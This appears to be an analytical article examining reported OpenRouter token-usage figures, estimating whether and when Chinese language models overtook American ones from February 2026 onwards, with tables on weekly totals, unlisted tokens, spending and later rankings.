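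New use on this scale has precedents. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, Demirer and colleagues found that some releases mainly draw in new users while others mainly replace competing models. They put Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 in the first group. Both became popular without an immediate drop in the use of other models.

### Launch surges and the steady base

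The overlapping rankings also give average daily use for the two new models:

| Period | M2.5 (trillions a day) | GLM-5 (trillions a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to 14 February | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 15 to 17 February | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 18 to 21 February | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 22 to 24 February | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Both models peaked within a week of launch. At its peak, M2.5 processed nearly as many tokens in a day as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had processed in a week (552 billion) when it led the rankings earlier in the year. M2.5 then lost about half of its daily volume in a week, partly because free access ended. New models normally grow quickly at first and then lose some of their use. According to Tunguz (2025), which used OpenRouter's 2025 data, most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within the first month.

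DeepSeek V3.2 was the only one of the four with steady use. Its weekly total rose slowly from 0.63 trillion tokens in early February to 0.80 trillion at the end of the month. Kimi K2.5 was older than M2.5, but it was going through a slower surge of its own, so it was not a steady part of the base. Its weekly total rose from 0.86 trillion to a peak of about 1.38 trillion in the week of 8 to 14 February, when M2.5 arrived, then fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 trillion by the end of the month.

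To see how much the overlap mattered, suppose M2.5 had come out after Kimi K2.5 had settled at 0.7 trillion tokens a week, and before GLM-5 existed. If M2.5 and V3.2 had the same use as they really did, the Chinese totals would have been:

- Launch week: 1.44 + 0.70 + 0.74 = 2.88 trillion, instead of 4.04 trillion
- The week after: 2.58 + 0.70 + 0.75 = 4.03 trillion, instead of 5.26 trillion

The overlap therefore added about 1.2 trillion tokens to each week's total. If the launches had been spread out, the Chinese models would have just missed the American total of 2.94 trillion in the launch week and passed it easily a week later, though with a smaller lead than they actually had.

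Only M2.5 was big enough to raise the Chinese total above the American one without another surge at the same time. Without M2.5, GLM-5's 0.90 trillion tokens, plus 0.70 trillion for Kimi K2.5, 0.75 trillion for V3.2 and up to 0.5 trillion for M2.1, come to at most 2.85 trillion. Kimi K2.5's peak, plus V3.2 and M2.1, comes to about 2.6 trillion.

These sums probably overstate the effect of the overlap. Models launched together compete for the same developers, so Kimi K2.5 might have kept more of its use if M2.5 had come out later, and GLM-5 might have had a higher peak in a week with fewer releases.

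The number of launches also made little difference. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists ten main open-weight releases between 27 January and 17 February, six of them from 12 February onwards. The six included M2.5, GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and two large models from Ant Group. Apart from M2.5 and GLM-5, none of the six had reached OpenRouter's top ten by 25 February, so the other four each had fewer than 450 billion weekly tokens.

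The newspaper's weekly totals also obscured the size of the surge, because M2.5's busiest three days, Sunday to Tuesday, were split between two of its weeks. Mordi, also writing for AIGazine, gives M2.5's total as 3.07 trillion tokens over an undated seven-day period, which must have ended between about 18 and 20 February. In that period, M2.5 alone processed more tokens than all the American models combined in either of the newspaper's weekly totals.

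### Did American use really fall?

The newspaper's American total fell from 2.94 to 2.70 trillion tokens, but the individual models don't show a fall of that kind. These estimates use the same method as those for the Chinese models:

| Model | 9 to 15 February (trillions) | 16 to 22 February (trillions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.77 | 0.86 | +0.09 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.55 | 0.67 | +0.11 |
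| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.63 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.54 | −0.10 |
| Total of these four | 2.49 | 2.69 | +0.20 |
| Trinity Large Preview (free) | 0.44 | 0.46 | +0.02 |
| Total of all five | 2.93 | 3.15 | +0.22 |

The newspaper's figure of 2.94 trillion tokens matches the combined use of all five American models in the crossover week, but its figure of 2.70 trillion for the following week matches only the top four. The missing model could be Trinity or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had about the same use. It's unclear why the second figure omits one of them, since both were still in OpenRouter's top ten on 22 February. Counting the same models in both weeks, American use grew by about 8%.

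The directions of change in the table are partly inferred, and the one for Opus 4.6 matters most. If its use was falling instead of rising, it would have had about 0.78 trillion tokens in the crossover week, and the top four's combined use would have fallen slightly. That is unlikely, because Ullah's list puts Opus 4.6 below Sonnet 4.5 for what was probably 11 to 17 February, and Opus 4.6 was ahead by the 22nd.

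Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained use slightly too late to push another model off the newspaper's list. A new version can split a model's traffic and leave both versions too small for the list, and Demirer and colleagues found that new Sonnets mostly take use from older ones. But Sonnet 4.6 had only about 6 billion tokens in the seven days to 17 February and 448 billion in the next seven, so it probably had about 300 billion in the newspaper's week, too few to displace another model. A few days later, it entered OpenRouter's top ten in last place and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped out.

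The newspaper's total did miss some American growth, because it included Sonnet 4.5 but not Sonnet 4.6. Between the weeks of 11 to 17 and 18 to 24 February, Sonnet 4.5's use fell by about 0.11 trillion tokens while Sonnet 4.6's rose by 0.44 trillion, so people leaving the old model can explain only about a quarter of the new model's tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had also been losing use before its successor came out. Together, the two Sonnets grew from about 0.63 trillion tokens in the crossover week to 0.85 trillion in the next.

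Counting all five American models in both weeks barely changes the result for the crossover week, but it cuts the Chinese lead for 16 to 22 February from 2.46 trillion tokens to about 2 trillion. It also makes that lead depend more on M2.5. Without M2.5, the Chinese total would have been 2.58 trillion, which is 0.57 trillion below the American total when all five models are counted and roughly level with it otherwise.

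## Does the crossover appear on other counts?

Chinese models overtook American ones at different times depending on the measure, and were still far behind on spending in April 2026. Among open-weight models, they had led since the summer of 2025. In use by American companies on OpenRouter, they moved ahead in March 2026. The date for OpenRouter as a whole is less certain than reported, because *National Business Daily*'s totals left out roughly two fifths of the tokens. A complete count would probably have shown American models ahead in the week of 9 to 15 February and the two countries about level a week later.

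### How the list shaped the totals

The newspaper's national totals count only the nine or ten models on OpenRouter's weekly list. Lv (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage for Third Straight Week* that five of the top nine models in one week of March were Chinese. This method favours a country with a few very popular models over one whose customers spread their use across many.

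In February, the Chinese share was also larger when fewer models were counted. KrASIA reported that Chinese models had nearly two thirds of the tokens among the month's top five models. The 61% share that Ullah reported is 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens that the top ten processed. The same 5.3 trillion is 44% of the 12.1 trillion that Gülen gives for the whole platform. Gülen's headline called the 61% a market share, and Ullah wrote that Chinese models handled most of the activity on OpenRouter, but the figures don't support either claim.

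The model missing from the American total for 16 to 22 February is most likely Arcee AI's Trinity Large Preview, since the other candidate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked only tenth. The omission looks like an oversight. Trinity was free, but the newspaper doesn't seem to have excluded free models from the Chinese total. Growth rates in GMT8 Press' *The number of calls to large AI models in China increased* (2026) imply a Chinese total of about 9.9 trillion for 23 to 29 March, and the Chinese models in OpenRouter's 1 April ranking reach that level only if StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which was also free, is included.

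When a model moves from eleventh place to ninth, all its tokens enter the national total at once, which can make a country's use appear to jump. In early August, the American total rose 109% in a week, to 9.17 trillion tokens, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). OpenAI was offering summer discounts at the time, so some of that growth was real.

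### How much did the list leave out?

Estimates of OpenRouter's total usage in February range from 7 to 13.95 trillion tokens a week. The lowest is from *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026), a profile by the research firm Sacra, which gives 1 trillion tokens a day for that month. This is too low for the second half of February, because the top ten models alone had 9.16 trillion tokens in OpenRouter's ranking of 22 February.

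Gülen's total of 12.1 trillion tokens appears alongside model figures for 11 to 17 February, so it probably covers those days. The reported 13.95 trillion seems more likely for 16 to 22 February. With Trinity counted, 40% of that total would be outside the list, close to the 41% for the week of 30 March, when GMT8 Press gives both platform and listed totals. With 12.1 trillion, the share for 16 to 22 February would be only 31%. But the top ten hardly grew between the two February periods, so a rise of almost 2 trillion in the platform's total would be surprising, and 12.1 trillion may be right for both.

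The unlisted tokens could have changed which country was ahead. If *C* is the listed Chinese total, *A* the listed American total and *U* the number of unlisted tokens, American models were ahead if their share of the unlisted tokens was more than:

1/2 + (*C* − *A*) / 2*U*

This assumes that Chinese models processed all the other unlisted tokens. With *C* = 5.16, *A* = 2.70 and *U* = 6.09, the result is 0.5 + 2.46 / 12.18, or about 70%.

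| Week | Assumed platform total (trillions) | Unlisted tokens (trillions) | Share American models needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 15 February | 12.1 | 5.04 | 62 |
| 16 to 22 February | 12.1 | 4.24 | 79 |
| 16 to 22 February | 13.95 | 6.09 | 70 |

Moving Trinity into the American total lowers the 70% to 68%. Models from other countries, such as the French company Mistral's, would lower all three thresholds, because their tokens count toward neither the Chinese nor the American total.

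### Who made the unlisted models?

OpenRouter also publishes weekly totals by developer, which include models too small for the list. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) uses a year of these totals, collected from the rankings page on 14 April. The table shows the last four weeks of that year, along with Codesota's estimates of spending, which are explained later in this section.

| Developer | Country | Tokens (trillions) | Share of tokens (%) | Average price per million tokens | Share of estimated spending (%) |
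|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | US | 10.15 | 13.3 | $1.12 | 7.0 |
| Xiaomi | China | 9.90 | 13.0 | $1.47 | 9.0 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 9.71 | 12.7 | $0.77 | 4.6 |
| Anthropic | US | 9.44 | 12.3 | $7.95 | 46.3 |
| OpenAI | US | 7.47 | 9.8 | $5.25 | 24.2 |
| MiniMax | China | 7.24 | 9.5 | $0.48 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek | China | 4.84 | 6.3 | $0.30 | 0.9 |
| Zhipu AI | China | 4.58 | 6.0 | $1.82 | 5.2 |
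| StepFun | China | 3.66 | 4.8 | $0.16 | 0.4 |
| xAI | US | 0.74 | 1.0 | $0.55 | 0.3 |
| Nvidia | US | 0.23 | 0.3 | $0.19 | 0.0 |

The Chinese developers in the table had 52% of the tokens and the American ones 37%. Smaller developers, including Moonshot AI in those weeks, had the other 11%. So by April, Chinese models led by only 1.4 to 1 on a nearly complete count. The newspaper's totals for 30 March to 5 April, 12.96 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 3.03 trillion for American ones, imply a lead of 4.3 to 1.

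OpenAI and Google account for most of the difference. OpenAI processed nearly 1.9 trillion tokens a week, which would have put it second in the 1 April ranking if they had all gone through one model. But its usage was split among several models, none of which was in the top ten. Google processed about 2.5 trillion a week, but the ranking included only one of its models, Gemini 3 Flash, with about 1 trillion.

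OpenRouter's top ten also had no OpenAI model on 22 or 25 February. Codesota says OpenAI's share stayed at roughly 10% over the year. If it was 10% in mid-February, OpenAI's models processed about 1.2 trillion tokens that week, slightly more than the Chinese lead of 1.18 trillion.

For a fuller estimate, the mix of unlisted tokens in spring can stand in for the mix in February. The platform processed about 49.7 trillion tokens in the two weeks from 23 March to 5 April, going by GMT8 Press's figures. Listed Chinese models had 22.8 trillion and listed American models had 6.0 trillion, which leaves 20.9 trillion outside the list. Codesota's shares would give Chinese developers 26.0 trillion of the full 49.7 trillion and American ones 18.2 trillion. Subtracting the listed tokens gives this split for the unlisted ones:

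- American: 12.2 trillion, or 59%
- Chinese: 3.2 trillion, or 15%
- Smaller developers: 5.5 trillion, or 26%

Applying those percentages to February gives:

| Week | Assumed platform total (trillions) | Chinese estimate (trillions) | American estimate (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 15 February | 12.1 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 16 to 22 February | 12.1 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 16 to 22 February | 13.95 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

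On this estimate, American models were still ahead in the week of the reported crossover, and would have been for any platform total above about 9.8 trillion tokens. The following week is too close to call, because differences between the developers' tokenizers could easily produce a gap of 0.2 trillion tokens.

The estimate is weakest in assuming that the unlisted tokens had the same mix in February. Chinese models may have had a larger share of them then, because MiniMax's M2.1 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash were probably just below the top ten. The estimate gives the unlisted Chinese models a total of 0.8 trillion tokens in the crossover week. If they had 1.8 trillion, and American use was as estimated, the two countries' models would have been level. That is a lot for models outside the top ten, but it is possible.

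Anyone with an OpenRouter account could settle the question using the company's Data API, which supplies daily totals for the top 50 models going back to January 2025. But the totals leave out requests with "zero data retention", a setting under which the host keeps no copy of the text. Companies with confidential data seem most likely to choose that setting. If they also prefer American models, the published totals understate American use.

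By October, the Chinese models' lead no longer depended on where the unlisted tokens went. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models, 18.97 trillion for American models and 172 trillion for the whole platform. Even if every unlisted token had gone to an American model, the American total would have been 85.26 trillion, slightly below the Chinese total.

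### American companies on OpenRouter

Human Progress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies* quotes figures that the broadcaster CNBC published in July for American companies alone. Chinese models had more than 30% of these companies' tokens in every week since 8 February, and 46% in the highest week. Their share averaged 11% over the previous 12 months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

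This is good evidence that something changed in the week of the crossover, but a share of just over 30% would normally leave American models well ahead. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a July item from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says Chinese models first overtook American ones among American companies in March. It puts the Chinese share at a record of about 58%, three times the mid-January level, after a brief rise to 63% in the first week of July. That implies a share of roughly 19% in mid-January, before Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 or M2.5 came out.

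CNBC's peak of 46% is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Quartz (2026) was still reporting 46% in early July, while eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes a figure of about 60% to Bloomberg later that month. CNBC's data may have ended before the July rise, or the reports may define an American company differently. The March date could still be right either way, because Chinese models with 46% of the tokens would be ahead of American ones if models from other countries had 10%.

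American accounts sent about 47% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025. If they still used American models more than Chinese ones in February, Chinese models could lead overall only if users in other countries favoured them by a wider margin. Some of those users may well have done so, but the March date fits the estimate that a complete crossover came somewhat later than the reported one.

The shift was much smaller among American businesses overall. Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, tracks its customers' spending on AI. In July, 6.1% of those that paid for any AI also paid for a platform that serves open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. Ramp counts each business once regardless of how much it uses, so a few companies running agents heavily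 could send huge numbers of tokens to Chinese models and barely change the percentage. These platforms also serve American open-weight models, so not all of the 6.1% were using Chinese ones.

Chinese models were gaining customers on other American platforms too. Harpreet Arora of Vercel, a cloud company that also gives developers access to many models, told CNBC that daily use of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 grew about 27-fold in its first full week there. The number of customers using it grew about 80-fold, so the growth didn't come from one or two heavy users. Quartz repeated these figures, which start from launch, when use was close to zero.

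### Open-weight models alone

Among open-weight models, Chinese models took a clear lead in the summer of 2025, about half a year before February 2026. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used monthly data from OpenRouter on the ten most used open-weight models. The Chinese share of those models' tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

Meta accounted for most of the American decline. Its Llama models had 37.4% of these tokens in January 2025 and had dropped out of the top ten by August. DeepSeek took over much of that use and reached 75.6% in June, then fell to 31.1% by January 2026 as other Chinese developers caught up. Xiaomi rose from nothing to 27.2% within about a month of releasing MiMo-V2-Flash in December. M2.5's rapid rise in February therefore had a recent precedent.

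Like the newspaper's totals, Lambert and Brand's data cover only a top ten, so they miss use spread over many models. The 2025 study by Aubakirova and colleagues, which covers every open-weight model on OpenRouter, found a much smaller gap. Open-weight models from the rest of the world averaged 13.7% of weekly tokens over the year, and Chinese ones averaged 13%. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025) reports both figures, though its headline wrongly describes use on OpenRouter as global. The yearly average includes the months before the Chinese surge, so a Chinese lead by the end of 2025 is compatible with both studies.

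Downloads support the summer date. On Hugging Face, the cumulative total for Chinese models passed the American total in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, mostly of small models that people can run on their own computers. None of OpenRouter's top ten in February was a Qwen model. Downloads don't measure use very well, because automated software tests can download a small model thousands of times, while a host may download a large one once and serve it to thousands of customers.

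To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand divide each model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. GLM-5 scored 20.2 after 30 days, meaning it had about 20 times as many downloads as that model. Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days, although its use on OpenRouter was falling by late February. Companies may have been moving it to their own servers, or the people downloading it may not have been the ones using it on OpenRouter.

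If Chinese models already led among open-weight models, the change in February was that they caught up with closed American ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December. If Chinese models had 72.7% of that quarter, they had roughly 18% of the total, close to the 19% that Wallstreetcn's figures imply for American companies in mid-January. In the ranking of 22 February, four Chinese models had 61% of the top ten's tokens, and Trinity was the only American open-weight model in the top ten.

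### Spending

American models were far ahead in spending throughout. Quartz reported that Justin Summerville, a data specialist at OpenRouter, said Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. At those discounts, a Chinese model has to process 2.5 to 10 times as many tokens to bring in the same money. The Chinese token total in the crossover week was only 1.4 times the listed American total.

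The ranking of 22 February and the prices at the time give a rough estimate for that month. The table assumes that 6% of each model's tokens were output, as in the average request in the 2025 study, and ignores caching.

| Model | Tokens in the week (trillions) | Price per million tokens | Estimated spending (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.83 | $0.35 | $0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.10 | $0.74 | $0.82 |
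| GLM-5 | 0.950 | $0.44 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.742 | $0.29 | $0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.628 | $6.20 | $3.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.549 | $3.72 | $2.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.838 | $0.65 | $0.54 |

Customers would have spent about $2.4 million on the four Chinese models and $6.5 million on the three American ones. Opus 4.6 alone would have brought in more than all four Chinese models combined, even though it processed about a ninth as many tokens. Caching would lower all these amounts but wouldn't change the proportions much unless users of some models relied on it far more than users of others. Free use of M2.5 and GLM-5 would further reduce what users themselves paid for the Chinese models.

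Codesota's estimate for March and April is similar. Codesota multiplied each developer's tokens by the average price of its models, weighted by how much customers used each one. American developers received 78% of the estimated spending and Chinese developers 22%. Anthropic alone received 46.3%, with 12.3% of the tokens.

The estimate has several weaknesses:

- **Old prices:** Codesota applied April's prices to the whole year. Its history therefore can't show how price cuts, such as the one for Claude Opus in November 2025, affected spending.
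- **Missing developers:** The shares of spending add up to 100%, while the shares of tokens add up to 89%. Codesota must have left smaller developers out of the spending total, so everyone else's share is slightly too high.
- **Free use:** Step 3.5 Flash was in the ranking of 1 April as a free version, but Codesota still gives StepFun's tokens an average price of $0.16 per million.
- **Too much output:** Codesota puts spending on Opus 4.6 at $25 million a month for 2.4 trillion tokens, or about $10.40 per million. With input at $5 and output at $25, more than a quarter of the tokens would have to be output, over four times the proportion in the 2025 study.

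OpenRouter keeps about 5% of what customers spend, so its revenue provides a check on the total. Sacra estimates that this revenue was running at $50 million a year in March, which implies that customers were spending about $1 billion a year, or $77 million every four weeks. Codesota's token counts and prices imply spending of $162 million over four weeks, about twice as much. The high proportion of output tokens explains part of the gap, and caching discounts probably explain much of the rest.

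None of this would reverse the result. If output made up 6% of tokens, Opus would cost about $6.20 per million tokens, 40% less than in Codesota's estimate. Even if that reduction applied to every American model and to no Chinese one, American developers would still have had twice the revenue of Chinese developers.

Spending also rose as Chinese use grew. OpenRouter's annualised revenue was $19 million at the end of 2025, by Sacra's estimate, so it grew about 2.6-fold over the next three months, which included the crossover. Its revenue per token later fell by about 60% as customers chose cheaper models, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

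### What the Chinese developers gained

Average daily use through MiniMax's programming subscription was more than ten times as high in February as in December, compared with more than six times for the M2 series as a whole, according to the statement that GMT8 Press reproduced. The February average includes eleven days before M2.5 came out, so use was probably higher by the end of the month. Subscribers connect directly to MiniMax, so their tokens don't appear in OpenRouter's rankings. MiniMax gave multiples but no token counts, so the growth can't be compared with the trillions of tokens on OpenRouter.

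Zhipu's February price rise for its own programming plan also points to strong demand outside OpenRouter.

The OpenRouter traffic brought in little money. At the prices in the February table, M2.5's 2.58 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 February would have cost about $0.9 million, Kimi K2.5's about $0.8 million and GLM-5's about $0.4 million. Caching would have reduced those sums, and other hosts received part of the money. Even if MiniMax had received the full $0.9 million every week for a year, the total would have been about $47 million, less than a tenth of the $620 million it raised from its stock listing in January. First place on OpenRouter was probably more valuable to MiniMax as publicity for its own subscriptions and API.

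### OpenRouter's share of world use

OpenRouter processed between 1.7 and 2 trillion tokens a day in mid-February. In March, China's National Data Administration said the country was processing 140 trillion a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenRouter's traffic was therefore equal to at most about 1.4% of China's. At that rate, China would process the Chinese models' lead in the crossover week, 1.18 trillion tokens, in about 12 minutes.

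TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, estimates that OpenRouter handles 1% to 2% of the world's tokens but doesn't explain the estimate. The upper half of that range is too high if the Chinese government's figure is right, because that figure covers only China and the world total must be larger. The summary also suggests that the largest user of language models may be Google, whose AI-generated search answers don't pass through OpenRouter.

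OpenRouter is also more useful to developers who want to compare open-weight models, or switch between hosts when one is cheaper, than to a company that uses only Claude and has little reason to pay a middleman. TBPN Digest makes the same point. The rankings therefore probably overstate the share of open-weight models among developers outside China.

OpenRouter's data also leave out most use of Chinese models inside China, so the bias doesn't run entirely in one direction. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from a newsletter of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), compares China's 140 trillion tokens a day with the roughly 1 trillion that Chinese models processed on OpenRouter. The OpenRouter figure is too low for April, when the models the newspaper listed averaged 1.85 trillion a day by themselves, but correcting it hardly changes the comparison. Many of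 the OpenRouter tokens also came from developers outside China, so OpenRouter accounts for an even smaller share of use within China.

The rankings have limited coverage, and OpenRouter says they measure adoption, not quality. Some models use more tokens than others for the same task, so it says a higher token total "does not by itself mean a model is preferred". By September 2026, OpenRouter's rankings page also listed the leading models for each kind of task by their share of spending.

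China's official total can't show whether Chinese models have overtaken American ones worldwide, because it counts tokens by where companies process them. It therefore excludes tokens that an American company processes by running M2.5 in Virginia. A worldwide comparison would also need the tokens that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic process for their own customers, counted in the same way.

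## Did the Chinese lead last?

The February lead lasted two weeks. American models were probably slightly ahead again in the last week of February, and they also led in the second half of April, after free Chinese models dropped out of the ranking. Chinese models have led every week since 27 April, and by late November they accounted for more than half of all tokens on OpenRouter. None of the four February models is still in the top ten, but all four developers have newer models there.

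### From February to April

These are *National Business Daily*'s totals in trillions of tokens, with gaps where only part of the count is available:

| Week | Chinese models | American models | Whole platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 22 February | 5.16 | 2.70 | 12.1 to 13.95 |
| 23 February to 1 March | – | Probably ahead | – |
| 2 to 8 March | 4.19 | 3.63 | – |
| 9 to 15 March | 4.69 | 3.29 | – |
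| 16 to 22 March | 7.36 | 3.54 or 2.95 | 20.4 |
| 23 to 29 March | 9.86 | 3.01 | 22.7 |
| 30 March to 5 April | 12.96 | 3.03 | 27.0 |
| 6 to 12 April | 5.83 | 4.07 | – |
| 13 to 19 April | 4.44 | 4.91 | 20.6 |

Later reports suggest that American models led in the last week of February. Lv called 16 to 22 March the third week in a row with a Chinese lead, and CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026) called 30 March to 5 April the fifth, so both counts start on 2 March. In April, Coinlive reported that American models had taken the lead for the first time in nearly two months, which also points to an American lead in the week of 23 February.

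The American lead that week was probably small. In the ranking that CGTN reported on 28 February, after use of M2.5 had dropped, the four Chinese models together had between 3.7 and 4.1 trillion tokens. Gemini 3 Flash was the only American model ranked above DeepSeek V3.2, so five American models together could have had at most 4.2 trillion, about 0.5 trillion more than the low end of the Chinese range.

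Sources differ on how many tokens American models processed from 16 to 22 March. *Token Surge Drives Chinese AI Models' Rise* (Lv and Science and Technology Daily, 2026) gives 3.54 trillion, up 7% from the week before, while *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* (besthub.dev) gives 2.95 trillion, down 10%. The higher figure covers four models, and the difference of about 0.6 trillion is roughly what the smallest of them, probably Gemini 2.5 Flash, would have processed. The growth rate for the following week in Li's *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* also implies 2.95 trillion, so the newspaper seems to have settled on the lower figure. Chinese models processed at least twice as many tokens as American models by either figure.

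### Why the Chinese total tripled in March

M2.5 stayed in first place until 15 March, but newer models produced most of the growth after that. The Chinese total rose by 57% in the week of 16 March, when Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro took first place and the free version of StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash came second.

Developers were using MiMo-V2-Pro before they knew who had made it. It first appeared on OpenRouter as Hunter Alpha, according to *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's company blog, and Hunter Alpha was in the newspaper's list for 9 to 15 March. If the newspaper left it out of the Chinese total at that point, part of the 57% rise came from reclassifying existing use. But use of the model also grew afterwards, and by 1 April it was processing 4.65 trillion tokens a week, more than all the American models on the list combined.

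Alibaba added even more in the first week of April. OpenRouter's *Qwen* (2026) dates the release of the free version of Qwen3.6 Plus to Thursday 2 April. By Sunday, that version had processed 4.6 trillion tokens. CCPIT reports that it processed over 1.4 trillion on Saturday alone, a record for the platform. An earlier preview version processed another 1.64 trillion that week, and the two versions supplied 48% of the Chinese total. Chinese models would still have led by more than two to one without them.

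### The reversal in April

The Chinese total then fell by two thirds in two weeks, to 4.44 trillion for 13 to 19 April. This is exactly the sum of Coinlive's figures for the four Chinese models on that week's list: DeepSeek V3.2 (1.28 trillion), MiMo-V2-Pro (1.15 trillion), M2.5 (1.05 trillion) and MiniMax's newer M2.7 (0.96 trillion). Neither Qwen3.6 Plus nor Step 3.5 Flash was on the list.

The end of free access is the most likely reason for Qwen's disappearance. Codesota counted 9.71 trillion tokens for all Qwen models over the four weeks to mid-April. The two versions of Qwen3.6 Plus used 6.24 trillion of those in the week of 30 March, which leaves at most 3.47 trillion for the other three weeks. Qwen's use must therefore have fallen by at least 2.8 trillion in the week of 6 April, when the Chinese total fell by 7.1 trillion. MiMo-V2-Pro's traffic was also down by three quarters from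 its level on 1 April, even after recovering somewhat in the week of the reversal.

Most of the use that had been free apparently stopped, and few of these users seem to have moved to American models. Between the weeks of 30 March and 13 April, the listed Chinese total fell by 8.5 trillion tokens and OpenRouter's total fell by 6.4 trillion.

The American total rose by 62% over the same two weeks, mainly because more American models made the list. In the week of 30 March, Chinese models took the first six places, and the three American models on the list averaged 1.01 trillion tokens each. Two weeks later there were probably five American models, averaging 0.98 trillion. A complete count might have shown a larger American lead, since the list left out 55% of the platform's tokens and American models had most of the unlisted tokens earlier that spring.

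### What started the unbroken run?

The week of 16 to 22 November was the 30th of the current run, so the run began in the week of 27 April. American models were therefore presumably also ahead from 20 to 26 April. Two Chinese models came out that week, just in time to affect the next week's use.

Tencent released Hy3 preview, a model for agents, on 22 April. OpenRouter's *Tencent* (2026) lists a free version that was available until 8 May. On one day of the free period, prompts made up 160 billion of the roughly 164 billion tokens the model processed, which suggests that agents were sending most of the requests. Tencent (2026) announced on 6 May that Hy3 preview was first on OpenRouter with 3.66 trillion weekly tokens, four times as many as the week before. All the listed Chinese models combined had processed only slightly more in the week of the April reversal.

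The other release was DeepSeek V4, which reporters had expected before Lunar New Year. OpenRouter lists the first version of the smaller V4 model as V4 Flash 0423, so it probably dates from 23 April. According to the consultancy Sinolytics, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million output tokens for V4 Flash, a third less than for V3.2. By early June, V4 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter and MiniMax's new M3 was in the top three, according to PulseAugur's *Chinese AI Models Lead Global API Calls for Six Weeks*.

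The free Hy3 preview may have started the run, but it can't explain why the run continued after 8 May. V4 Flash explains that better. In June, Tunguz described a wider pattern in which use of open models surged after each cluster of launches. The February surge faded before the next big Chinese launches, but from late April, when use of one popular Chinese model declined, another was usually popular.

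### Free and anonymous models after April

Free offers continued to move the rankings. Tencent released the full Hy3 in July, and Willison (2026), in *tencent/Hy3*, noted that it would be free on OpenRouter until 21 July. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌* ranks it second for 3 to 9 August, with 8.05 trillion tokens. Unlike Qwen3.6 Plus, Hy3 seems to have kept many of its users once they had to pay.

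Two anonymous models spread even faster:

- **Ox Alpha** was free and processed 11.6 trillion tokens in its first three days in August, according to 未来科技界 (2026), in *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首*. That tied it for first place, and many people suspected Zhipu had made it.
- **Space Bunny Alpha** appeared on 23 September and reached nearly 14 trillion tokens within the week, according to *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (2026). Independent tests led some people to suspect MiniMax, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter confirmed this.

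Neither Ox Alpha nor Space Bunny Alpha could have changed which country was ahead. When Ox Alpha appeared, the other Chinese models in the top 20 had 44.5 trillion tokens and the American ones had 19.8 trillion. If Ox Alpha had been American, the American total would have been only 31.4 trillion. In Space Bunny Alpha's first week, the Chinese total was 62.2 trillion and the American total was 14.2 trillion.

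By September the Chinese lead didn't depend on models listed as free either. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 6 September, the top ten included eight Chinese models, with a total of 59.1 trillion tokens, and two American models, with 16.5 trillion. Only two of the ten were free versions, the Chinese MiniMax M3 (5.0 trillion) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (3.6 trillion). Without them, the totals are 54.1 trillion and 12.9 trillion, a slightly larger Chinese lead in relative terms.

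### How large is the lead now?

The totals grew quickly in the autumn, again in trillions of tokens:

| Week | Chinese models | American models | Whole platform | Listed Chinese share of platform (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 | 48 |
| 5 to 11 October | 86.7 | 19.0 | 172 | 50 |
| 16 to 22 November | 111.2 | 19.2 | 210 | 53 |
| 23 to 29 November | 165.9 | 18.3 | 252 | 66 |
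| 30 November to 6 December | 135.4 | 21.3 | 235 | 58 |

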